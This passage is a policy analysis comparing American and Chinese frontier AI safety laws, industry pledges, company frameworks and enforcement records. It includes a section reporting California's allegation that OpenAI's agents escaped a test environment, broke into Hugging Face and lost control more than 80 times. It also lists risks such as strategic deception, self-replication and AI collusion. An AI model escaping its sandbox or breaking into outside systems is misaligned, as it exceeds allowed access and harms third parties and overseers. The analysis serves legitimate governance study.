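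California returned to auditing in 2026 with two measures, SB 813 and AB 1405. An analyst should read both before entering "not found" for an audit duty in California, because SB 53 alone cannot show whether one exists.

### Federal actions, ranked by legal force

No comprehensive federal AI statute existed in early December 2026. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described states as moving ahead without one. Existing federal actions vary greatly in force.

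| Action | Whom it binds | What a developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department directive on Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic | Suspend the model |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Federal agencies | Nothing |
| Testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Companies that sign, as far as the terms bind them | Provide access for testing |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nobody in law | Set up internal controls and outside auditing, voluntarily |

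The Fable 5 directive had the most immediate effect, but it is the hardest to compare with a Chinese rule. It was an order to one company about one model, and it didn't require other developers to run a test, observe a threshold, or seek approval before their next release. The right entry is a binding duty on Anthropic, triggered by the order itself. Other companies may well have become more careful afterwards, but they would have been responding to government power rather than complying with a duty.

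According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the December 2025 order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court, and it cut off part of a federal broadband fund to any state whose AI rules count as "onerous". Neither measure releases developers from SB 53.

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that the institute would receive access to major new models before and after their release. To record any duty beyond providing access, an analyst would need the text of each agreement, especially any terms on withdrawing or on releasing a model before testing is complete. If the government and the company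 have not published those terms, the finding for them is "unknown because the documents are unpublished".

The White House accord belongs with the industry pledges because nobody can enforce it in court, although President Trump called it "morally binding". He signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Developers face a penalty for breaking the Illinois duty but not for breaking the accord's similar auditing promise, although a president's signature could make the two look equally official.

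### Whether federal law could displace the state duties

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. So far, attempts in Congress to pre-empt state AI laws have failed or stalled. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft from June 2026 that would freeze state laws for three years.

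The main bill is now the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (a Republican), Lori Trahan (a Democrat) and others introduced on 23 July 2026. Like the state laws, it covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements, which vary with the developer's size. If the bill passed, some American duties would move from the state to the federal level.

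As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those subjects make up most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. An analyst would have to check the final clause to see whether "new" exempts laws that states have already passed.

Trahan proposed a different rule on 19 November. Under her "floor pre-emption", state laws that protect the public more than the federal act would survive, and weaker ones would be pre-empted. For example, if Congress set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and required no audits, California's 15-day deadline would lapse, but Illinois's audit requirement would remain. It would be harder to decide whether a state law with a longer deadline but a heavier penalty was more protective.

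The bill's prospects are uncertain. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her office had not released the full text by late November.

Technology companies argue that one national rule would spare them from differing state requirements. At a December panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, warned that states could adopt different definitions of AI products. That concern is weaker for frontier safety than for AI regulation generally, because California, New York and Illinois share their main definitions almost word for word. One sufficiently detailed framework could probably satisfy all three, and a company that reports every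 incident within 72 hours will also meet California's deadline. The Illinois audit does add a cost. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, argued on the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections instead of removing them.

The courts have settled very little. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before any court ruled. The act mainly concerned discrimination by automated systems, so even a ruling against it would not have decided whether SB 53 stands. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement, under which federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The proposal does not change any developer's duties. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law.

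Federal pressure can still affect which state laws exist. In February 2026, the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill with the same thresholds as SB 53. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, but it may have helped keep new duties from becoming law. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to introduce it again.

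### Comparing state-written and company-written tests

China's assessment standard applies the same 31 risks and pass rates to every provider, while the American state laws assign each large developer the same ten topics but let it write its own thresholds and tests. The difference is partial, because Chinese providers write their own test questions and New York's office might add its own requirements.

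A shared standard makes duties easy to compare. An analyst who knows that two Chinese chatbots went through the same assessment can tell which risks and pass rates applied to both without reading either company's policies. Results are harder to compare because providers send them to the regulator. A shared standard also gives no information about risks its drafters left out, such as help with biological weapons.

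American frameworks clearly show what each company has promised about such risks, and SB 53's release summaries should show some of what it found. But compliance depends on what each company promised. Suppose one developer promises to test for biological risks four times a year and misses one test, while another promises a single annual test and completes it. Only the first has breached SB 53, although it ran three times as many tests, so counting violations would rank it below the developer that tested less. The law may also encourage companies to promise less so that they have fewer commitments to breach.

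A new version of a Chinese standard applies to every provider from a published date, whereas an American company can revise its framework at any time. The analyst should save a dated copy of each version and judge the company's conduct against the one in force at the time of the conduct.

Comparing a Chinese assessment with compliance under SB 53 is even harder. A Chinese provider passes by meeting an outside standard that mainly concerns content, while an American developer complies with its framework by keeping its own promises about catastrophic risk. To find out which company's model is more dangerous, an analyst would need results from the same capability test on both.

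## Placing industry pledges and company policies

Developers in both countries also make joint safety pledges by signing a text that an industry body or a government has prepared. A company that breaks such a pledge faces no legal penalty for the breach itself, although readers can mistake a pledge from an institute under a Chinese ministry for regulation, or one that ministers announce at a summit for a treaty.

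The analyst should record a joint pledge as voluntary and note who convened it, how close the convenor is to the government, and which version each company signed. The convenor's closeness to the government does not change the pledge's legal force, but it may affect how likely the pledge is to become law. Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that AIIA working groups produced recommendations and a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020, which laid the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan's history of those rules gives more weight to the Communist Party's worries about news apps, so the AIIA's work was probably one source among several.

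| Pledge | Convenor | Convenor's link to the state | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIIA commitments, December 2024 | AIIA, with CAICT as its secretariat | Close: CAICT belongs to MIIT, which also guides the AIIA | CAICT collects companies' accounts of what they do |
| Revised commitments, July 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association, with CAICT in the lead | An official has confirmed government support, but the exact relationship is unclear | CAICT plans disclosures and tests |
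| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | British and South Korean governments | The convenors are governments, but neither regulates Chinese or American companies at home | No official inspector; outside groups track publication |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Its member companies | Independent | Nobody outside the membership |

### The AIIA commitments

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) consist of six promises. Each of the seventeen signatories undertakes to:

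- appoint a leader and a team for AI safety, and set its own "risk baselines";
- have specialists attack its models in tests before each release or update;
- protect its training data and its users' data;
- monitor its infrastructure and prepare for security incidents;
- disclose its safety measures and its models' capabilities and limits;
- study the risks of frontier applications such as agents and robots.

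The English text lists the signatories under translations of their legal names. DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research", 01.AI as "Beijing Zero One Everything Technology" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu Technology". An analyst who searched the text for "DeepSeek" would wrongly conclude that the company had not signed.

The pledge covers some activities that the Interim Measures do not. The signatories promised to test their models before release, and they did not limit this promise to any country or method of release. They also promised "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects. The pledge may therefore cover DeepSeek's downloadable models even if no binding rule requires DeepSeek to test them.

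The companies' testing commitments are much less impressive. For large models, they prioritized general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. A developer could run all these tests without checking whether its model helps people build weapons. The "risk baselines" sound like the capability thresholds in American frameworks, but each company chooses its own, and the pledge does not commit it to do anything if a model crosses one.

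Singer argues that the AIIA commitments closely resemble the Seoul commitments and probably drew on them directly. Both include adversarial testing, internal safety structures and transparency about a model's limits, sometimes in identical language. The main difference, he says, is that only the Seoul signatories agreed to set red lines and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed them. He suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive in China when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Red lines with planned responses are the core of a frontier safety framework, so an analyst should record a match on testing and disclosure but not on withholding a dangerous model.

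### The 2025 revision

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Unlike the British and American AI safety institutes, it does not appear to have been set up to test models itself, according to Singer and colleagues. At its July 2025 session in Shanghai, an official from China's economic planning commission said that several institutions had founded it "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes this as the first public confirmation from an official. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) notes that the association still had no dedicated staff or budget that October.

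The same session produced the revised pledge, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It kept the first five commitments and added a seventh on international cooperation. CAICT presented frontier risk prevention as another addition, and the sixth commitment now includes preventing AI abuse in "high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI notes that the new text does not define these risks. The revision also omits the phrase "uncontrollable elements", which the 2024 version used about agents and robots. The newer text is therefore somewhat stronger on misuse and arguably weaker on loss of control.

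It is unclear which companies accepted the revision. Concordia AI counts five new signatories (Honor, Vivo, Sangfor, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) alongside the original seventeen. Elmgren and colleagues write that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round. A reader commenting on their article disputes this, claiming that the second round was only a plan for future work and that DeepSeek had already disclosed how it carried out the first version. The preamble doesn't settle the matter, because it attributes the launch to the association's members, which are mostly research bodies. It is safest to record DeepSeek's signature on the 2024 text and mark its acceptance of the revision "unconfirmed".

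In March 2025, CAICT began collecting accounts of how companies carry out the commitments, and by July its website had summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found the summaries generic, with little detail about any one company. CAICT also says it will promote the pledge through disclosures and testing. The testing could become a real check, but the results that ChinAI describes are mostly anonymised, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular signatory kept its commitments.

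Chinese companies have since signed narrower pledges on AI agents. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) describes a July 2026 pact from the China Internet Association on personal information. In November, CAICT and other founders, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, issued a convention with eight measures. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), these include security defences and user protection, as well as compatibility between products and faster adoption in industry. Neither summary mentions tests for dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI describes CAICT as central to standard-setting, safety evaluations and company commitments, so analysts should check whether later standards use wording from these pledges.

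### The Seoul commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* reports that their promises include accountable governance and, in the extreme, not developing or deploying a model whose risks the company cannot sufficiently mitigate. According to MLex (2025), the signatories also agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would assess risks and when they might decide not to deploy a model.

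The Seoul pledge needs at least two rows on the recording sheet. The promise to publish a framework comes from the pledge, while any promise to run a particular test comes from the framework the company later writes. A company can keep the first promise by publishing a weak framework, but a company that publishes nothing breaks it even if its internal procedures are excellent.

No official inspector checks compliance with the pledge, and an earlier summit pledge had produced little of the access it promised. Four developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to open their systems to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three had not yet done so for the British institute, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

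The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) found that all five American developers in its index had published a safety framework. It rated two of the frameworks as substantially implemented and one as in progress, and found the extent of implementation unclear for the other two. The two highest ratings relied on the companies' own survey answers, so they are weaker evidence than an audit.

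The Frontier Model Forum is further from government than the other convenors. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 as an industry-funded nonprofit, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It mainly develops shared practices, and in 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Membership alone does not commit a company to test a particular model. The information-sharing agreement may contain firmer duties, but an analyst who cannot see its terms can only enter "unknown because the documents are unpublished".

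### Chinese signatories without a framework

The Seoul commitments are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the view that Chinese companies lack safety frameworks because the state regulates them. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen signatories. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. None of the three Chinese companies is known to have published the framework it promised.

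State regulation cannot excuse this, because the Interim Measures had already been in force for nine months when Zhipu signed its pledge and for almost eighteen when the other two companies signed theirs. The Measures also do not forbid providers from publishing thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A company that thought filing with the regulator made a framework unnecessary could have declined to sign, as most Chinese developers did.

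Z.ai promised to publish a framework, and internal measures do not fulfil that promise. The Future of Life Institute does credit the company with some meaningful measures for responding to incidents and reducing threats from internal use, and these measures are relevant to how safe its models are.

Companies outside China have also failed to publish. Comparing the twenty signatories with the twelve companies that METR counted in December 2025 leaves five outside China without a framework:

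- IBM and Inflection AI in the United States;
- Mistral in France;
- Samsung in South Korea;
- the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

Any of them could have published one since, so an analyst should check again before using the list.

On these figures, none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, compared with twelve of the other seventeen. If the eight companies without published frameworks were a random selection from the twenty, the chance that they would include all three Chinese companies would be about 5%. Something about the Chinese companies' situation, such as regulation, politics or cost, may well have mattered. But three companies are a small sample, and the companies that published include most of the largest developers, which have more staff and attract more scrutiny.

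| Company | Promised at Seoul to publish a framework | Published one | How to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Promise kept; enter each duty in the framework separately |
| Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI | Yes | No | Promise present but not kept; framework not found |
| IBM, Mistral | Yes | No | The same |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | No | No | No Seoul promise; framework not found |

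DeepSeek and Alibaba belong in a different row from Z.ai because neither signed the Seoul commitments. All three companies lack a framework, but only Z.ai broke a promise to publish one. DeepSeek and Alibaba did sign the AIIA commitments, which include disclosing safety measures, but a company could honour that without publishing any thresholds.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory framework

China does have a detailed public text on catastrophic risk that resembles the American frameworks. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It covers seven dangers:

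- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- uncontrolled AI research and development by AI systems;
- strategic deception;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI systems.

The framework sorts models into three zones using two limits, a "yellow line" that serves as an early warning and a "red line". A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where its developer can deploy it routinely and keep monitoring it. If a model crosses the yellow line, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control deployment. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. An accompanying technical report evaluated 18 leading models and found none above a red line.

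This is more specific than anything in TC260's guidance, but it is only a template. Concordia AI quotes its purpose as a "guideline for general-purpose AI model developers", and it binds only the developers that adopt it. The laboratory's tests of a company's model do not count as adoption, since the company may have had no say in them.

The wording of an adoption would also matter. A company that writes that it "refers to" the Shanghai framework when managing risk commits itself to very little. If it instead writes that it will not release any model in the red zone, it has promised a specific action under a specific condition, and the analyst can enter "present in company policy". The same test applies to the laboratory, which develops its own models, because publishing a guideline for others does not show that it has promised to follow the guideline itself.

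Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors risks from frontier models. In August 2026, it ran a newsletter headline saying that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The result may be a good reason for concern, but the threshold is Concordia AI's own, and crossing it does not create a duty for a developer that never adopted it.

### What Chinese developers have disclosed

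Chinese developers have published some safety information outside any framework. Concordia AI found that three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. The other ten may have run tests without publishing the results, and the three that published may not have committed to publishing again.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has been more open than its Chinese peers. It was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. In an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company answered that it had released the same version of its latest flagship model that went through the final round of safety evaluations. This is useful to know because a developer that keeps training a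 model after testing it may release something with different capabilities. But the company did not say in that answer which dangers it tested for or which result would have stopped the release. The answer also describes one past release, so it does not create a duty for the next one.

Alibaba Cloud has no framework either, but the institute found that it disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. It also described a two-layer arrangement in which both the team behind the Qwen models and Alibaba's security team handle safety. DeepSeek has not published the results of its reported tests for dangerous capabilities.

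More recent steps are mostly company actions rather than promises. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September 2026. Its headlines that autumn also covered a new safety department at ByteDance and Kimi's efforts to curb offensive cyber use. A staged release can give a developer time to find problems before more people get access. It becomes an obligation only if the developer states in advance that later models will go through the same stages, preferably with the conditions for moving from one to the next. On the evidence so far, none of these steps substitutes for a framework.

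### How American companies weakened their pause commitments

Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Magic have safety frameworks, as do the five American companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of the earliest policies and found that each set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's safeguards were insufficient.

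Companies have since added exceptions, often concerning competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping its general pause commitment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute criticised these three companies and Meta for retreating from such pledges.

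The companies have a serious argument for making a pause conditional. If a cautious developer stops while less careful ones continue, models may become just as dangerous, with worse safeguards. But each company can use the same argument to keep going, and a promise that lapses when competition is intense will fail in the conditions that make it useful. Like other exceptions, the competitor condition belongs in the "required act" field.

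Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of an industry-wide pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. According to the institute, each proposal depends on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to stop first, and the proposals do not define what would trigger or end a pause. The proposals are policy positions, so they do not replace the unilateral promises that the companies weakened.

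Some revisions strengthened the frameworks. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use, and Anthropic committed to third-party audits. Axios also reports that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that its panel includes several advocates who share its concern. That is a reason to check the panel's judgments against the framework texts, but readers can confirm that a pause commitment was removed by comparing two versions of a framework, without relying on the panel.

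### Clear promises that companies can withdraw

A company's promise can be clearer than a state rule because the company is writing about its own models. The company can name a capability, describe the test, set the threshold and say what will happen above it. China's Interim Measures have to cover hundreds of providers, so they describe the security assessment only in general terms. An outsider can tell what would breach a precise company promise. Many frameworks are not that precise, though, and the Future of Life Institute criticises several for lacking quantitative thresholds.

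A company can also easily withdraw its promise because it controls the text. The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures before adopting them, but even under SB 53, a company can change its framework without a public draft or another body's agreement, unless it has promised otherwise.

Companies need some freedom to revise their policies. METR notes that they expect to do so as they learn more about the risks. A developer that could never correct a bad threshold would probably avoid setting precise ones. A useful compromise would be for a company to require outside review before it lowers a threshold, but not before it raises its safeguards.

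Z.ai cannot rewrite a joint pledge such as the Seoul commitments by itself, but it could leave its promise unfulfilled without announcing anything. An unchanged pledge on a government website therefore does not show that its signatories still follow it.

An analyst should keep withdrawn promises on the recording sheet and add an end date. The entry for Anthropic's pause commitment, for example, would read "present in company policy until February 2026". Deleting the entry would hide that the company had made the promise, and leaving it unchanged would imply that the promise still applies.

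## Testing whether a written duty is enforced and followed

An entry on the recording sheet shows what a developer is supposed to do, but the developer might ignore the duty and the regulator might never enforce it. An analyst can check what happens in practice in four steps.

1. Look for enforcement records, such as fines, removals and court cases, and note which breach each one punished.
2. Look for evidence of compliance, such as filing numbers, published test results and audit reports.
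3. Check whether the model behaves as the rule requires.
4. Record what outsiders cannot see.

Each piece of enforcement evidence also needs a status label. An allegation is a claim that a developer broke a duty, an investigation means an authority is gathering evidence, and a finding is a decision by a court or regulator that the breach happened. A company's admission may settle what happened but leave open whether the company broke any rule.

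### What China's filing totals show

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing in China, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and features that call someone else's filed model had completed registration. The earlier figures below come from Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

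| Date | Services filed | Apps and features registered |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 346 | Not given |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These totals count only successful applications. Without the number of rejections, an analyst cannot calculate a pass rate or tell whether the CAC is strict. The totals are also cumulative, so they may include services that have since closed.

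The filing system is more useful for checking a single product. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires live apps to display the name and number of the filed or registered model they use, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page. If the number is missing, the provider may have skipped filing or just failed to display the number.

A valid number shows that the provider completed the procedure, but it reveals little about the quality of the tests. Providers send their assessment reports to the regulator and generally do not publish them, so outsiders cannot see the questions, the scores, who graded the answers, or whether the provider has changed the model since. Baidu released its chatbot Ernie Bot 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect, which Hogue-Spears presents as an example of how published requirements help companies that prepare early. That may be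 right, but the speed of the launch does not show how thorough the testing was.

### What Chinese regulators punish

The CAC's main recent enforcement effort was a campaign against misuse of AI, which began in April 2026. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists seven targets for its first phase, including unfiled models, weak content filtering, missing labels on AI-generated content and poor safety management of open-source models. In July, the state news agency Xinhua published the results of that phase:

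- more than 14,000 AI products dealt with, including websites, apps and agents;
- more than 6 million pieces of illegal information cleared;
- more than 26,000 accounts dealt with;
- more than 1,300 AI-related goods and nine open-source datasets taken down.

Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* says the authorities "removed" the 14,000 products, but the verb in the Chinese announcement, *chuzhi*, means "dealt with" and could include lesser measures. The announcement uses a different verb, *xiajia* ("take down"), for the goods and datasets. It also does not break down the 14,000 products by type of breach, so an analyst cannot assume they were all services that failed to file.

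According to Xinhua, the CAC published ten recent enforcement cases in September 2026, two of them involving providers that had skipped the security assessment. A Jiangsu company ran two websites that gave users access to several large models through their APIs. The regulator issued a warning, ordered the company to correct the problem and required strict action against the people responsible. A Sichuan company's program inside WeChat offered AI chat and image generation without an assessment or the required labels, and regulators ordered it offline.

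Neither company received a fine. Six of the other eight cases led to fines, all for breaches involving cybersecurity, data or personal information. The difference is consistent with the Interim Measures, which set no fine of their own. But the CAC chose these cases as typical examples, so they are not a random sample of its work.

The table separates penalties for procedural failures from penalties for what a model produced or could do.

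| Conduct | Example | Reported consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping the security assessment | Jiangsu company, 2026 | Warning, correction order, action against those responsible |
| Skipping the assessment and labels | Sichuan company, 2026 | Program taken offline |
| Inadequate labels | Three ByteDance products, 2026 | Summons, warning, correction order, action against those responsible |
| Vulgar chatbot content | Zhumengdao app, 2025 | Summons |
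| Releasing a model with dangerous capabilities | None in these records | None |

Regulators also act against large developers, as shown by the ByteDance case that the Hong Kong news service etnet reported in April. Mondaq's legal review *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reported the Zhumengdao case and found that penalties across China mainly concerned content safety and filing.

The 2026 campaign touched on catastrophic risk in one respect. In its announcement, the regulator praised MiniMax for identifying and blocking people who tried to use AI to write viruses and phishing software. This shows official interest in cyber misuse, but the praise was for stopping malicious users after launch, not for testing a model's capabilities beforehand. These records include no case of a developer being punished for releasing a model that could help with a serious attack.

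Official penalties may understate enforcement because private platforms do some of it. An unfiled app that a store rejects would probably never appear in a list of penalties. Huawei now checks filing and labelling before it accepts generative AI services in its app store, according to the same announcement. Shanghai regulators had fifteen platforms remove unfiled AI products and related material in 2025, and Mondaq reports that platforms had taken down more than 2,700 agents by June.

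### What the China Media Project tests show

The assessments are unpublished, so outsiders have to test the models to look for the effects of the filing standards. In 2025, the China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models were Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek's R1-0528.

The researchers chose the topic from a set of sample test questions marketed as a supplement to the filing standard. A body involved in drafting the standard helped write the set, which treats Uyghur cultural preservation efforts as "undermining national unity".

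Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended no programmes and instead gave stock replies about the Chinese government's efforts to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's model named some programmes but also promoted government initiatives. Asked another question from the sample set, Zhipu's model denied that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process".

The answers suggest that Chinese models follow the political priorities in the filing standards, even in English. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because the China Media Project did not score the answers or report repeated trials. It also did not compare the models with American ones. The tests cannot separate the effect of filing from that of the wider censorship system, which might also lead a developer to train a model to avoid these topics. When the tests were run, GB/T 45654-2025 had not yet taken effect,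 although its predecessor was already in use.

The standard also might not count polite stock replies as refusals, even when they contain no useful information. A model could therefore stay within the 5% limit on refusing acceptable questions while still avoiding the subject.

The China Media Project uses these results to argue that "AI safety" in China puts political security first. It adds that ten of the seventeen companies that signed the AIIA commitments had contributed to the filing standards. The evidence supports that reading of the standards, but it does not show how the same models respond to requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, because the researchers did not test such requests.

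### Evaluations of dangerous capabilities

Evaluations by outside institutes come closer to answering that question, although the best-documented Chinese evaluations come from institutes with links to the state. In 2025, CAICT rated two code-generation models high risk, according to Zhang and colleagues, while the Shanghai AI Laboratory found no model above its red lines. Concordia AI reported in August 2026 that several models had crossed a key threshold.

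These results do not necessarily conflict. CAICT tested the safety of generated code, the laboratory applied its own limits to a wider range of dangers, and Concordia AI's result came a year later, when models were more capable. An analyst should record each result with its date, the model version and the threshold used.

None of the three results shows that a developer broke a Chinese rule. For example, the filing standard sets no limit on a model's ability to write attack code, so a provider could comply and still receive CAICT's high-risk rating. The rating is better evidence that the standard doesn't cover this risk than that a provider violated it.

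An evaluation would need to match the wording of the rule to serve as evidence of compliance. For example, an evaluator could ask a filed chatbot new questions about the standard's 31 risks and compare the results with the required pass rates. The evaluator would need to use the public Chinese service, because the same model may lack the service's filters when it is downloaded or run by another company.

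### California's case against OpenAI

The main American case began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California announced a formal investigation in September, according to its Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco.

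IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Neither is a direct claim under SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, so the state might cite a breach of SB 53 to support the first claim. An analyst should search the complaint for SB 53 before recording that California has not alleged a breach.

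California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI gave it this number, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that it is higher than the company had disclosed publicly. This is so far the state's account of what OpenAI admitted. IBTimes UK cautions that these were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

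OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The choice of law affects the possible penalty. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both named OpenAI entities liable, the penalties would total $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be a much larger sum.

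The state may have relied on broader laws because SB 53 fits the incident poorly. The act's reporting duty covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked California to amend the act to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. That request suggests a gap in the act, though OpenAI also benefits if people believe existing law did not require such monitoring.

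The lack of a finding under SB 53 is weak evidence that companies are complying. The act has been in force for less than a year, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private parties cannot sue over noncompliance. Employees can sue over retaliation, so an analyst should search for those cases too. The attorney general's office may also lack the facts it needs. It told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about the incidents (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

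### Federal and multistate inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, but did not say whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later, it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an Axios report that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.

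A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop the testing that led to the July breach until it can show such testing is safe. The coalition claims that the company "may have violated" state and federal laws, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

| Matter | Status | What it establishes |
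|---|---|---|
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Allegation | The state believes that OpenAI broke California law |
| Attorneys general's letter | Allegation | The coalition thinks that OpenAI may have broken the law |
| FTC inquiry | Investigation | The agency is collecting evidence |
| CAC's Jiangsu case | Finding by a regulator | A provider skipped a required assessment |

American authorities have made detailed allegations but not yet proved them. The CAC has published findings, but its summaries are only a few sentences long, omit the company's side and conceal most of each company's name. Counting cases would therefore be a poor way to compare how strictly the two countries enforce their rules.

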